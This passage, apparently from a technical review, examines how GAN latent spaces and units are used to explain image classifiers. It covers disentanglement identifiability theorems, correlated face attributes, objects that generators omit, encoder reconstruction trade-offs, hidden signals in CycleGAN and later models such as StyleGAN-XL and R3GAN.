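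Newer methods have not settled whether these explanations are useful to clinicians. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) presents a GAN that explains medical classifiers. Its list of main contributions includes tests on tuberculosis and brain-tumour images, but no evaluation by clinicians. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves to future work whether clinicians find its images useful for checking models.

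### Searching for the image a neuron prefers

For decades, neuroscientists have shown animals pictures of faces, trees or houses and recorded which ones make a neuron respond. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, the neuroscientist Binxu Wang points out that people choose these pictures, so the test may leave out the patterns that the neuron responds to most strongly. A neuron that responds to a picture of a cat might be responding to the texture of the fur.

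With a generator, researchers can search for a neuron's preferred picture instead of choosing from a fixed set. If r(x) is the neuron's firing rate when the animal sees picture x, the aim is to find

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_z\; r(G(z))$$

GANalyze solved a similar problem by following gradients through the network that scores memorability. A living neuron provides no gradient, only a firing rate for each picture, so the search has to work by trial and error:

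1. Generate pictures from several random latent vectors and show them to the animal.
2. Record how strongly the neuron responds to each picture.
3. Keep the latent vectors with the strongest responses, combine them and add small random changes.
4. Generate new pictures from the results and repeat.

Suppose the latent vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) produce 20, 30 and 5 spikes per second. The search could drop the third and average the other two in proportion to their responses, which gives (0.4, 0.6), then try several points nearby. Every trial takes recording time, so it helps that a latent vector has far fewer numbers than a picture has pixels. The generator needs a latent space but doesn't have to be a GAN.

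Wang and Carlos Ponce, a neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School, used generative AI to create test pictures guided by neurons' responses, and published the results in *Nature Neuroscience*. Judging by its title, the paper found that neurons' preferences align with both object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy, the series of brain areas that process what an animal sees. A manifold is a continuous family of images, such as all the views of one object. If neurons respond to textures as well as objects, a label such as "face neuron" can reflect the researcher's choice of pictures more than the cell's actual preferences.

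A successful search finds a picture that excites a neuron more than the others tried. Another picture, in a part of the latent space the search never reached, may excite it even more, and the result doesn't show what the neuron contributes to the animal's perception.

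## Whether the discovered concepts are the right ones

The doubt about the label "face neuron" also applies to the concepts that researchers find in GANs, and here a mathematical argument supports it. A collection of images doesn't determine which factors produced it, so no method is guaranteed to find the right ones without labels or further assumptions.

### One set of images, many sets of factors

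Suppose a generator has two latent numbers, each an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The number z₁ controls the smile and z₂ controls the hair colour. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

u₁ and u₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ are again independent standard normals.

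A second generator can take u₁ and u₂ as its inputs, undo the rotation and then do whatever the first generator does. It produces the same images with the same probabilities, but raising u₁ by 1 raises z₁ by 0.71 and lowers z₂ by 0.71, so the smile and the hair colour change together. The discriminator receives only finished images, so it can't distinguish the two generators. If the first generator starts by multiplying the latent vector by a matrix, the second needs only a different matrix there. The GAN objective therefore doesn't favour the generator that keeps smile and hair colour separate.

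Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that such mixing is always possible. For any smooth distribution of two or more independent latent numbers, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with these properties:

$$P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u), \qquad \frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j$$

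The first property means that f(z) has the same distribution as z. The second means that, almost everywhere, every number in f(z) depends on every number in z. If a representation separates the factors in z, it must mix the factors in f(z), and nobody can tell from the images which set is the true one.

The theorem doesn't depend on the round shape of the normal distribution. To mix two uniform numbers between 0 and 1, one can convert each to a standard normal, rotate the pair and convert back. The pair (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.76).

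More data doesn't help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple classifier finds the right answer given unlimited labelled examples. However, the theorem assumes independent latent numbers, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) states. It applies to a GAN's random input, but doesn't directly apply to StyleGAN's W space, where the numbers can depend on each other. The researchers expect a similar result for dependent numbers.

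### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models to test how well existing methods separate factors in practice. All were variational autoencoders (VAEs) rather than GANs. A VAE has an encoder that turns an image into a slightly noisy latent code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. The study combined six VAE methods, six strengths of the training term meant to encourage disentanglement, 50 random seeds and seven datasets with known factors, such as the size and position of a shape.

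On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Good settings also transferred poorly. Settings that scored best on one dataset and measure matched or beat a random choice in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, but in only 54.9% when the dataset and measure changed too. All the measures require the true factors, so someone without labels couldn't tell a good training run from a bad one.

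These percentages are a reason for caution even though they don't carry over to GANs, because many GAN studies examine a single trained generator and some of the InfoGAN results come from hand-picked runs. A concept that is clear in one generator may be mixed with others in another trained from a different seed.

### What the architecture favours

Locatello and colleagues prove that a method needs assumptions about both the model and the data to separate factors. They don't claim that separation is impossible in practice, and a generator's architecture supplies some of the needed assumptions.

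Inside a generator, rotating the channel values before a ReLU and rotating them back afterwards can change the result, because ReLU acts on each channel separately. If two channels have the values 3 and −1, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives 2.83 and 1.41, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −1. Individual units are therefore less arbitrary than individual latent numbers. The same holds for StyleSpace, because each scale belongs to one channel. This may partly explain why it scored so much higher on disentanglement than the random input. But people won't necessarily recognise what a channel does just because the architecture singles it out.

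Allen (2024) writes in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* that a VAE often disentangles automatically, whereas a standard GAN does not. The usual VAE encoder gives each latent number its own margin of error and treats these errors as uncorrelated. This favours decoders in which different latent numbers change the image in perpendicular directions, so the dot product of any two changes is zero.

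The two-number example for SeFa shows how this can rule out a mixed generator. A step along one latent number changed the output by (2, 1), and a step along the other changed it by (1, 2). These changes overlap, because their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Steps along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) change the output by (3, 3) and (1, −1), which have a dot product of zero. The diagonals are the unmixed factors by this standard, and SeFa finds them. But if both factors had equally strong effects, every rotation of them would pass the test.

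Allen proves a general version for smooth generators, including GANs. It requires the latent numbers to have perpendicular effects, and the size of each number's effect must not depend on the other numbers. If the latent numbers are also independent and a further condition rules out ties like the one above, the factors are unique except for their order and sign. Standard GAN training doesn't enforce these conditions, but researchers have added penalties that push generators towards them.

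### Allowing factors to depend on each other

*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes how the meaning of disentanglement changed after these results. Early work looked for statistically independent factors. Later definitions allow the factors to depend on each other and rely instead on identifiability, which means the data and the assumptions determine the factors uniquely, up to trivial changes such as reordering.

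Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) prove such a result without labels in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They again assume perpendicular effects, and add a technical condition on how these directions vary together. They replace independence with the requirement that every combination of factor values can occur, even if some are rare.

They illustrate this with the position of a ball on a rectangular field. The position can be described by the ball's distances from two adjacent sides, or by its distance and angle from a fixed point. In both descriptions, the two numbers move the ball in perpendicular directions. But the largest possible distance from the point depends on the angle, so some combinations of distance and angle fall outside the field. The distances from the sides are the preferred factors because only they can be combined freely.

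To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, which are generative networks that can run exactly in reverse. Ordinary flows matched the data but failed to recover the factors. Flows with a penalty on overlapping effects came much closer to recovering them, whether or not the factors were independent. The data were synthetic and designed to meet the theory's assumptions.

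The researchers also removed the preference for perpendicular effects from a VAE. On images of simple 3D scenes, a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18, though the original model's score varied widely between seeds.

Their proof is better described as an example of the assumptions that the 2018 theorem requires, though they present it as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. These assumptions can fail for photographs. Brighter light and paler skin both lighten the same pixels of a cheek, so two concepts that people easily tell apart have overlapping effects. And if a training set has no long-haired men, not every combination of concepts occurs.

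### Finding concepts by comparing classes

Another way to restore uniqueness is to use a little information beyond the images. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) assume that each image comes with class labels, such as "shark" or "turtle", but the concepts are unlabelled. "Nonparametric" means that they don't assume a particular formula for how concepts produce images.

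Other assumptions are that the concepts can be recovered from a perfect image and that they are independent of each other once the class is known. The classes must also vary enough, and the learned model must use no more links between classes and concepts than the true one.

The first theorem concerns pairs of classes. Suppose sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles have "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes separates "shell" from everything associated with sharks. It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from everything associated with turtles, but not from each other.

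Separating every concept that depends on the class requires a condition the researchers call structural diversity. For each concept, there must be a class that has it and one or more other classes that lack it but together have all the remaining concepts. If the only concepts are stripes, hooves and a mane, comparing zebras with horses isolates stripes, because horses have hooves and a mane but no stripes. Isolating hooves or the mane requires other comparisons. If every class-dependent concept meets the condition, the theorem guarantees that each can be identified up to order and a one-to-one change of scale. Concepts that don't depend on the class, such as lighting, can be identified only as a group unless further conditions hold.

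An earlier line of proofs required 2n + 1 classes for n concepts, or 41 for 20 concepts. Zheng and colleagues don't require a fixed number of classes, and if only some concepts meet the condition, their pairwise result still applies to those. But they acknowledge that barking and fur can't distinguish dog breeds that share both, and that some concepts in face photographs stayed entangled. Their method recovered concepts from synthetic data more accurately than a version without the structural conditions. For real images, they show edits that change the sleeve length of a pullover or the heel height of a boot.

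The proof supports concept discovery when informative class labels are available. It doesn't cover a face GAN trained without labels, and the experiments fit models by maximum likelihood rather than adversarial training. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't provide names for the concepts.

### Testing a concept after finding it

The non-uniqueness argument limits what a method can infer from unlabelled images, but researchers can add information later. In the rotated generator, someone who moves u₁ will see the smile and the hair colour change together and can reject u₁ as a concept. Ablations and edits can likewise test a candidate concept however it was found, but a person or classifier has to judge the result, which reintroduces the labels that the search avoided.

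*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) distinguishes two properties that such a test should check. Suppose a latent number is supposed to control size. Restrictiveness means that changing this number changes only the size. Consistency means that the size stays the same while this number is fixed, even if all the others change. The paper examines which of these properties different kinds of weak supervision can guarantee. Weak supervision is partial information, such as which images share a factor.

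Most GAN studies move one control and look for side effects, which tests something close to restrictiveness. A glasses control could pass this test and still be inconsistent if the age control also adds glasses.

Example images can also specify the concept directly. In *Show Me Examples*, Stracke, Bauer and colleagues (2026) give a model a query image and a set of images that define a concept. If the concept is shape and the query is a red circle, the model generates circles in other colours. This avoids the search for a single correct list of factors, but someone has to choose the examples.

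### Attributes that occur together

Even when a concept is recognisable, it may include something that often accompanies it in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues measured this for InterFaceGAN's directions in Progressive GAN, which was trained on the CelebA-HQ face photographs. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same:

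| Pair of attributes | Overlap of the directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and smile | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The two columns are similar because the correlation between two attribute scores equals the cosine between their directions when z is standard normal and each score is a multiple of nᵀz, where n is the attribute's direction. Under these assumptions, a generator that reproduces correlated attributes can't have perpendicular directions for them in its random input, so the overlap isn't a failure of the search.

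In *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the study, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that the correlations in generated faces were also close to those in the training photographs. Smile and gender were uncorrelated in CelebA-HQ but correlated in FFHQ. Which concepts are correlated in a model's images therefore depends on the photographs used to train it.

InterFaceGAN's projection step completely removes the overlap between concept directions while keeping most of the original direction. The age and glasses directions have a cosine similarity of 0.38, so projecting glasses out of age leaves a vector with √(1 − 0.38²) ≈ 92% of its original length. Projecting both age and gender out of glasses leaves about 84%. In the example faces, people who had become male when edited to look older kept their apparent gender after the projection, and glasses could be added without ageing the face. In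 one example with two projections, the hair blended into the background.

Projection, which subtracts the overlap between two directions, doesn't help separate age from glasses in StyleGAN's W space. The two directions are already almost perpendicular there, so projection changes almost nothing, and moving along the age direction still adds glasses. Shen and colleagues explain that the generator has learned an age direction that includes glasses. Nearly perpendicular directions therefore don't prove that two attributes are separate in the images.

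Side effects can also depend on which of two attributes is edited. In Progressive GAN, adding glasses made faces look considerably older, but making faces older barely affected the glasses score. The cosine between the two attribute directions can't represent this difference, because it is the same whichever attribute is edited.

Separating two attributes requires that all their combinations occur. Age and glasses can meet this requirement despite being correlated, because some young people wear glasses and some old people don't. A training set with enough of these rarer faces would give a generator more evidence for treating the two attributes as separate.

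### Units with several meanings

A unit may respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. One possible reason is that a layer with 512 units has to share them if it represents more than 512 concepts. Someone who names such a unit from the images that activate it most may notice only one of the things it responds to. That may be why one living-room unit looked like a sofa unit in those images but matched ceilings across a larger sample.

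Suppose a unit is strongly active in 20 images with sofas and more weakly active in 200 images with ceilings and no sofa. The 20 images with the strongest activation all support the label "sofa", but the label fits only 20 of the 220 images in which the unit is active, or 9%.

An overlap score is based on more than the top images, but a lenient threshold can still hide other concepts that a unit responds to. A unit whose mask exactly covers ten unrelated objects of equal size would get only one label, although its IoU with each object is just 1/10 = 0.1. That is above GAN Dissection's threshold of 0.05, and the unit would also meet the accuracy condition as long as the other nine objects covered less than a quarter of the image.

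Causal tests can also miss some of a unit's meanings. If researchers ablate a unit and count only the trees that disappear, they won't notice that the unit also helps draw fences.

### What people have confirmed, and a stronger test

Human studies of GAN concepts have mostly tested whether people can recognise a concept in the images that most activate a unit (GAN Dissection), in the effect of moving along a latent direction (Voynov and Babenko) or in animations (StylEx).

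All of these can succeed even when a label is incomplete. People may agree on "glasses" because glasses are the most obvious part of a change that also ages the skin. A unit's strongest examples are especially easy to agree on, but they leave out cases where the concept is present and the unit is inactive, as it was for many of the kitchen generator's windows.

The vocabulary study by Schwettmann and colleagues was more demanding because people had to match words to edits of new images. Accuracy dropped sharply between types of scene, so many labels that worked in one setting were unreliable in another.

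In a stronger test, people would see only a unit's label, such as "glasses", and predict how active the unit is in randomly chosen images, including ones where it is weak or inactive, or what an edit will change before they see the result. The images should also deliberately include uncommon combinations, such as young people with glasses and old people without them. A control group would make the same predictions using another unit's label, to show how much of the accuracy comes from the label rather than from guessing.

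Suppose a unit labelled "glasses" is active in 100 images, 60 of which contain glasses, and inactive in another 240 that also contain them. The label is right for 60% of the active images, but the unit is active in only 60 of the 300 images with glasses, or 20%. Reporting both figures would distinguish a unit that sometimes indicates glasses from one that reliably does. Repeating the test on a second generator, trained on the same photographs with a different random seed, would show whether the concept depends on one training run.

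## What a generator cannot show

Testing a concept by editing an image works only if the generator can draw the concept. If a generator can't draw glasses, experiments with it won't show how glasses affect a classifier's score. Its samples show only what it can draw, so finding what it can't draw requires comparing them with real photographs.

### Counting the missing objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, compared the objects in generated and real images for several types of scene. They used a segmentation network that recognises 336 classes of object to measure the area each class covered in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. Their Fréchet segmentation distance applies the FID formula to these areas instead of to Inception's features. For example, if curtains cover an average of 5 units of area in real bedrooms and 3 in generated ones, they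 add (5 − 3)² = 4 to the part of the distance that compares means.

| Compared with real bedrooms | Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, a GAN from 2017 | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

The last row shows how much distance arises from sampling alone. StyleGAN's distance is about four times as large, and its bedrooms contain too few doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN's churches have too few people, cars and fences. Rarity doesn't fully explain these gaps, because the generator produced too few people even though they are more common than fountains in the church photographs.

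### Rebuilding real photographs

A low count could also mean that the generator draws people so badly that the segmentation network misses them. To test this, Bau and colleagues started with photographs of objects that had low counts and searched for the closest images the generator could make.

A direct search for the latent vector failed with the 15-layer Progressive GAN, even on images that the generator had made itself. A poor copy of a photograph could therefore just reflect a poor search. The researchers made the problem easier by splitting the generator into early layers g₁ to g_n and a remainder G_f, then searching for the activations r that enter the remainder:

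$$G(z) = G_f\big(g_n(\cdots g_1(z))\big), \qquad r^{*} = \arg\min_r\; \ell\big(G_f(r),\, x\big)$$

Here x is the photograph and ℓ measures how much the copy differs from it. G_f can produce, from some r, any image that the full generator can produce, so if no r produces a person, no latent vector does either.

The search starts from an encoder's guess and makes small corrections at each early layer, with a penalty on large ones. On 100 generated images, it rebuilt the pixels with an accuracy above 99%. In copies of church photographs, the generator left out large human figures and fences instead of drawing them badly. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, a 2025 survey, still cites this result as evidence of what GANs omit.

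The 99% figure applies to images the generator is known to be able to draw. For a photograph, the penalty on corrections may prevent the search from finding a better copy, so a fence missing from one copy doesn't prove that the generator can't draw fences. The object counts also support the conclusion that it can't, and they don't rely on the search.

The generator can also replace an object with something plausible, so someone who saw only the copy would have no reason to suspect an error. For example, the bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

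### When the encoder drops the evidence

This matters for explaining classifiers because an edit starts from the encoder's copy of the photograph. Let x be the photograph, x̂ the unedited copy, x′ the edited copy and f the classifier's score. The total change in the score has two parts:

$$f(x) - f(x') = \big[f(x) - f(\hat{x})\big] + \big[f(\hat{x}) - f(x')\big]$$

Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a 0.90 probability of being abnormal. It gives the encoder and generator's copy of the X-ray 0.60, and an edited version of that copy 0.20. The edit explains only the drop from 0.60 to 0.20, because the drop from 0.90 to 0.60 happened when the image was copied.

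If the missing 0.30 came from a small lesion that the copy lacks, no edit of the copy can remove that lesion. A doctor who sees edits to the heart and the ribs but none to a lesion therefore can't conclude from this that the classifier ignores lesions. The retinal images in the StylEx study lost their signs of disease in much the same way when the researchers used an ordinary StyleGAN2.

Comparing f(x) with f(x̂) is an easy way to detect such a loss, and any study of this kind could report the comparison. But the scores can match even when details are lost, because the effects of two lost details can cancel out.

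The usual reconstruction errors are much less informative, because they average over the whole image. A spot of 10 × 10 pixels covers 0.15% of a 256 × 256 image. If the reconstruction erases the spot and the squared error there is 0.25, the average error rises by only 0.0004.

*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* claims the opposite, that a generator's features retain rare and subtle concepts that a classifier's features often omit. Its method fine-tunes the generator together with the encoder, which may improve the reconstructed images. But the training also pulls each latent code towards the average code, which could erase unusual details, and the paper reports no reconstruction error. The method's concept predictions are about as accurate as those from ordinary features, so they don't show that the generator retains more.

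### Faithful copies and easy edits

Wu and colleagues' comparison of StyleGAN2's spaces showed that closer copies can be harder to edit, and choosing an encoder involves the same trade-off. StyleGAN normally sends the same vector w to every layer. An encoder can reproduce more photographs if it chooses a separate vector for each layer, 18 in a generator of 1024 × 1024 images. Researchers call this larger space W+. Most of these combinations of vectors never occurred in training, so a copy may look right but distort when someone edits it.

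Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, measured this trade-off with two versions of an encoder. One version chooses the vectors freely. The other starts with a single vector and adds a small offset for each layer, with a penalty on large offsets. A discriminator also compares its vectors with genuine ones from W space. The table shows the LPIPS distance between photographs and copies, and how often people found the restricted encoder's edited images more realistic:

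| Images | Distance, free encoder | Distance, restricted encoder | Preferred edits from restricted encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.23 | 85.7% |
| Cars | 0.32 | 0.32 | 81.7% |
| Horses | 0.36 | 0.45 | 86.5% |
| Cats | 0.41 | 0.48 | – |
| Churches | 0.32 | 0.40 | – |

The restricted encoder reproduces images less accurately than the free encoder in every category except cars, but 87 participants clearly preferred its edits in all three categories they judged. In one example, the free encoder kept a horse's saddle but distorted the horse's head, while the restricted encoder drew a realistic head but lost detail in the saddle. The second result is better for editing photographs but worse for finding out whether a classifier relies on saddles.

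A copy can look realistic and still be wrong. Tov and colleagues give the example of a method that copies faces perfectly except that it adds a convincing beard to every man. People would find every image realistic, but FID would get worse because it compares whole collections of images, and the copies would contain too many beards. FID therefore reflects both copying errors and lack of realism, which may explain why the free encoder's edited faces had a better FID (62.5 against 81.1) although people preferred the restricted encoder's.

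*Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) describes another approach, which keeps the latent vector in W and slightly alters the generator until it reproduces the photograph. This can restore a missing detail, such as a lesion, but the detail may then depend on the altered weights, with no latent control that removes it. The search for attributes could therefore still miss it.

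### Changes that people cannot see

A generator can also add something that affects the classifier but that people don't notice. The clearest evidence for this kind of hidden signal comes from CycleGAN, which translates between two types of image using two generators. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, F, turns a photograph into a map, and the other, G, turns a map into a photograph. Besides realism, the training requires that a photograph survive the round trip, by minimising

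$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert$$

G recovered photographs almost identical to the originals from the maps F had made, even though a map doesn't show details such as the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. In one case, G restored the black dots on a white roof that looked plain grey on the map. F had encoded the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern.

Chu and colleagues located the information by adding noise to the maps. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for people to notice, damaged the recovered photographs almost as much as any noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the recovery. Smoother noise did much less damage, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine pattern rather than the visible map. They could also make G produce almost any aerial photograph by adding a faint signal to an unrelated map, much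 as an adversarial example makes a classifier give a chosen answer.

When a generator is trained with a classifier, the classifier loss also rewards patterns that people can't see. The reconstruction loss barely penalises faint patterns, and the discriminator penalises only those it can detect. A pattern that exploits a weakness of the classifier may therefore be easier to learn than a realistic sign of disease.

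Progressive exaggeration creates both incentives, because it uses a classifier loss and trains the generator to recover the photograph from its edited version. StylEx applies its classifier loss only to unedited copies, but if a StyleSpace channel carried such a pattern, AttFind would rank it highly. The CycleGAN result shows that training can produce hidden signals without anyone intending it, though it doesn't prove that either method hides them.

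### Checking for hidden signals

Adversarial patterns often work best on the classifier they were made for, so one test is to show the edited image to a second classifier. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, call the rate of agreement the oracle score. They tried three methods of adding or removing makeup in CelebA-HQ faces. The last column counts only edits that changed the first classifier's decision:

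| Method | First classifier changes its decision | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pixels | 96.1% | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent guided by an autoencoder | 81.1% | 32.8% |
| Invertible generative network | 99.3% | 89.9% |

The test reveals the second method's flaws, but it scores the first too highly, since its changes also look unrealistic to people. The result also depends on which models the researchers train. When they rescaled the pixel values of handwritten digits and retrained the models, agreement for the first method fell from 73.4% to 48.3%, although the edits were the same.

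Testing an explanation on a second classifier can also lead us to reject a correct explanation. The dermatology study found that pinker skin lowered one classifier's melanoma score and raised another's, even though everyone can see that edit. Conflicting scores are therefore a reason to look more closely, but they don't prove that the change is invisible.

Hvilshøj and colleagues also propose the Label Variation Score, which uses a separate classifier for each label and measures how much its prediction changes. Adding makeup should affect the prediction for "lipstick" but leave "smiling" nearly unchanged. The score can reveal side effects, but only for attributes that have labels.

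*Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (2021) trains a second classifier on the edited images. To check a smile classifier, the second classifier would learn from real faces without a smile and the same kind of faces with an added smile, then be tested alongside the original. If the added "smile" is only a faint pattern, the second classifier will probably learn that pattern and fail to recognize real smiles.

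One test that needs no second classifier is to add slight noise to the edited image, or save it as a JPEG, and check whether the decision stays flipped. The unedited image needs the same test, because some classifiers change their decisions under noise anyway. If the flip disappears, that suggests the signal is fragile, but real signs can be fragile too, such as the thin lines that fluid causes in a lung X-ray.

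Human judgement is also needed, but asking people whether they recognise an attribute isn't enough. An edit that adds visible glasses could also add an invisible pattern, and the pattern could be what changes the classifier's decision. A more informative test is to make the visible change by other means and check whether the classifier's score still changes, as the dermatology researchers did for pinkness.

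Changing the training may make hidden signals less likely. *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers* (2023) merges the classifier and the discriminator into one network that can also label an image "fake". However, this method explains the new combined network and can't be applied to a classifier that is already in use. Diffusion models don't remove the need for checks. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) found that edits towards badly chosen classes fail or become adversarial, though *CoLa-DCE* (2024) argues that such signals are unlikely to survive its decoder.

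### From faces to a thousand kinds of object

Most evidence for readable controls comes from generators trained on faces, one kind of animal or one type of scene. Faces are especially easy. In the encoder study, both versions reproduced faces more accurately than cars, horses, cats or churches.

ImageNet is a much harder test because its photographs cover 1,000 classes, from sharks to teapots. StyleGAN2 had a poor FID of 49.2 on it at 256 × 256 pixels. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022), in *StyleGAN-XL*, reduced this to 2.30, better than BigGAN's 6.95 and the 3.94 of a leading diffusion model of the time. They built on StyleGAN3, StyleGAN2's successor, and concluded that the main obstacle had been the training method, not the style-based design.

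StyleGAN-XL's discriminators judge images through the features of pretrained networks instead of raw pixels. In an early test at 128 × 128 pixels, this change and a smaller random input lowered the FID from 53.6 to 23.0. Later additions included a second pretrained network, more layers as the resolution grew, and a loss from an image classifier. Because FID also relies on a classifier, that loss could have improved the score without improving the images. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with an untrained Inception network, and StyleGAN-XL still did best, with 7.1 against 11.9 for the diffusion model.

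Generators that produce better images still have gaps in what they can show. Recall estimates the share of real images that resemble something the generator can produce. On ImageNet, it was 0.28 for BigGAN, 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL and 0.63 for the diffusion model without classifier guidance. By this estimate, almost half of ImageNet's photographs resemble nothing StyleGAN-XL can produce.

Copies of real photographs were also poor. StyleGAN-XL scored an average of 13.5 decibels in W space, a typical pixel error of about 21% of the brightness range. BigGAN scored 10.8 decibels, an error of about 29%. Altering the generator for each photograph made the copies almost exact, even for images unlike those in ImageNet, but there may be no control for changing a restored detail.

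The controls remained partly readable. Sauer and colleagues show edits for "smile", "no stripes" and "big eyes", and could apply directions from methods such as GANSpace. But they had noticeably more difficulty finding good edits through W than with StyleGAN2, while edits through StyleSpace tended to work better. They attribute this difficulty to StyleGAN3's design, so it isn't evidence that varied photographs make controls less readable. The selected examples also don't show how many controls work across classes. Earlier work on BigGAN found some recognisable directions and others whose meaning changed between classes.

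### Repairs in 2026

Zhou's overview listed accurate inversion of real images as future work, and medical researchers are still working on it. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* builds its edits from a database of explanations taken from training images that the classifier labelled positive. The edits therefore depend less on what a generator can produce, but the database cannot include a sign that is absent from those images.

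Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, use a flow model, which gradually transforms noise into an image, instead of a GAN. They acknowledge that nothing can recover a detail once their encoder has discarded it. To limit the loss, they train the encoder together with the generator, and retrain it when X-rays come from different machines. They also run the model with no change requested and measure how much the output differs from the original.

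Separate classifiers check whether an edit changed the requested attribute and preserved the others. When Xing and colleagues edited X-rays to look as if they had been taken from a different direction, the classifiers detected the new direction in 99.6% of images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but the original status for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in only 72.6%. A flow model that works directly on pixels, without first compressing the image, reached 76.2% for pleural effusion. The difference is consistent with compression losing small signs of disease, although some of the errors in both figures probably come from the classifiers.

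## Whether the advantage belongs to GANs and reaches other models

Xing and colleagues edited chest X-rays with a flow model, and the two studies with clinicians used autoencoders. Neither kind of model is a GAN, so editing an image to explain a classifier doesn't require adversarial training. It may matter more that, in a GAN, a compact latent vector determines the whole image and people can see the result of a change.

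### What the adversarial game contributes

Bojanowski, Joulin and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks*, trained DCGAN's generator without a discriminator. Their method, GLO, gives each training image x_i its own latent vector z_i, and adjusts these vectors together with the generator's weights θ:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\min_{z_i}\, \ell\big(g_\theta(z_i),\, x_i\big)\Big]$$

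Here ℓ measures how far the generator's image is from the original. To make new images, the researchers fit a Gaussian distribution to the learned vectors and sample from it.

Bojanowski and colleagues report that GLO, which has no discriminator, allows smooth interpolation between images and the kind of vector arithmetic that Radford and colleagues found in DCGAN, so neither property requires a discriminator. The experiment doesn't show that the generator's architecture is enough to produce them, because the images' latent vectors were initialized with principal component analysis, which already places similar images near each other. The discriminator probably contributes mainly realism. Bojanowski and colleagues note that squared error gives blurry images, and a blurry edit is a poor test of a classifier trained on sharp photographs.

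In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) kept the adversarial game but removed StyleGAN2's mapping network, styles and other special features. This worsened the FID on FFHQ faces from 7.52 to 12.46. A more stable loss and newer types of layer improved it to 7.05. After full training, their generator, R3GAN, reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

R3GAN produces excellent images without the W space and StyleSpace that made StyleGAN popular for interpretability, so not every good GAN has these controls. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R3GAN isn't suited to editing because it lacks features for inversion and disentangled synthesis. They didn't test whether its units or latent directions are interpretable. It still starts from a vector of 64 numbers, so researchers could search that input space for such directions.

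R3GAN's new loss could help with objects that a generator leaves out. The discriminator compares each generated image with a real one instead of judging it alone, and two penalties keep the discriminator's output from changing too steeply. In a test with 1,000 kinds of image made from handwritten digits, a small network with both penalties produced all 1,000 kinds using the new loss, but only 693 using the classic loss. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, R3GAN's recall was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for a version of BigGAN and about 0.63 for many diffusion models.

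### Where GANs stand in 2026

*The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) dates the move towards diffusion and autoregressive models to around 2020. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, includes a comparison in which guided diffusion models beat a large BigGAN on FID. Plain GANs still have uses where data are scarce. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate images of embryos. Huang and colleagues had not tested R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet photographs or on generating images from text.

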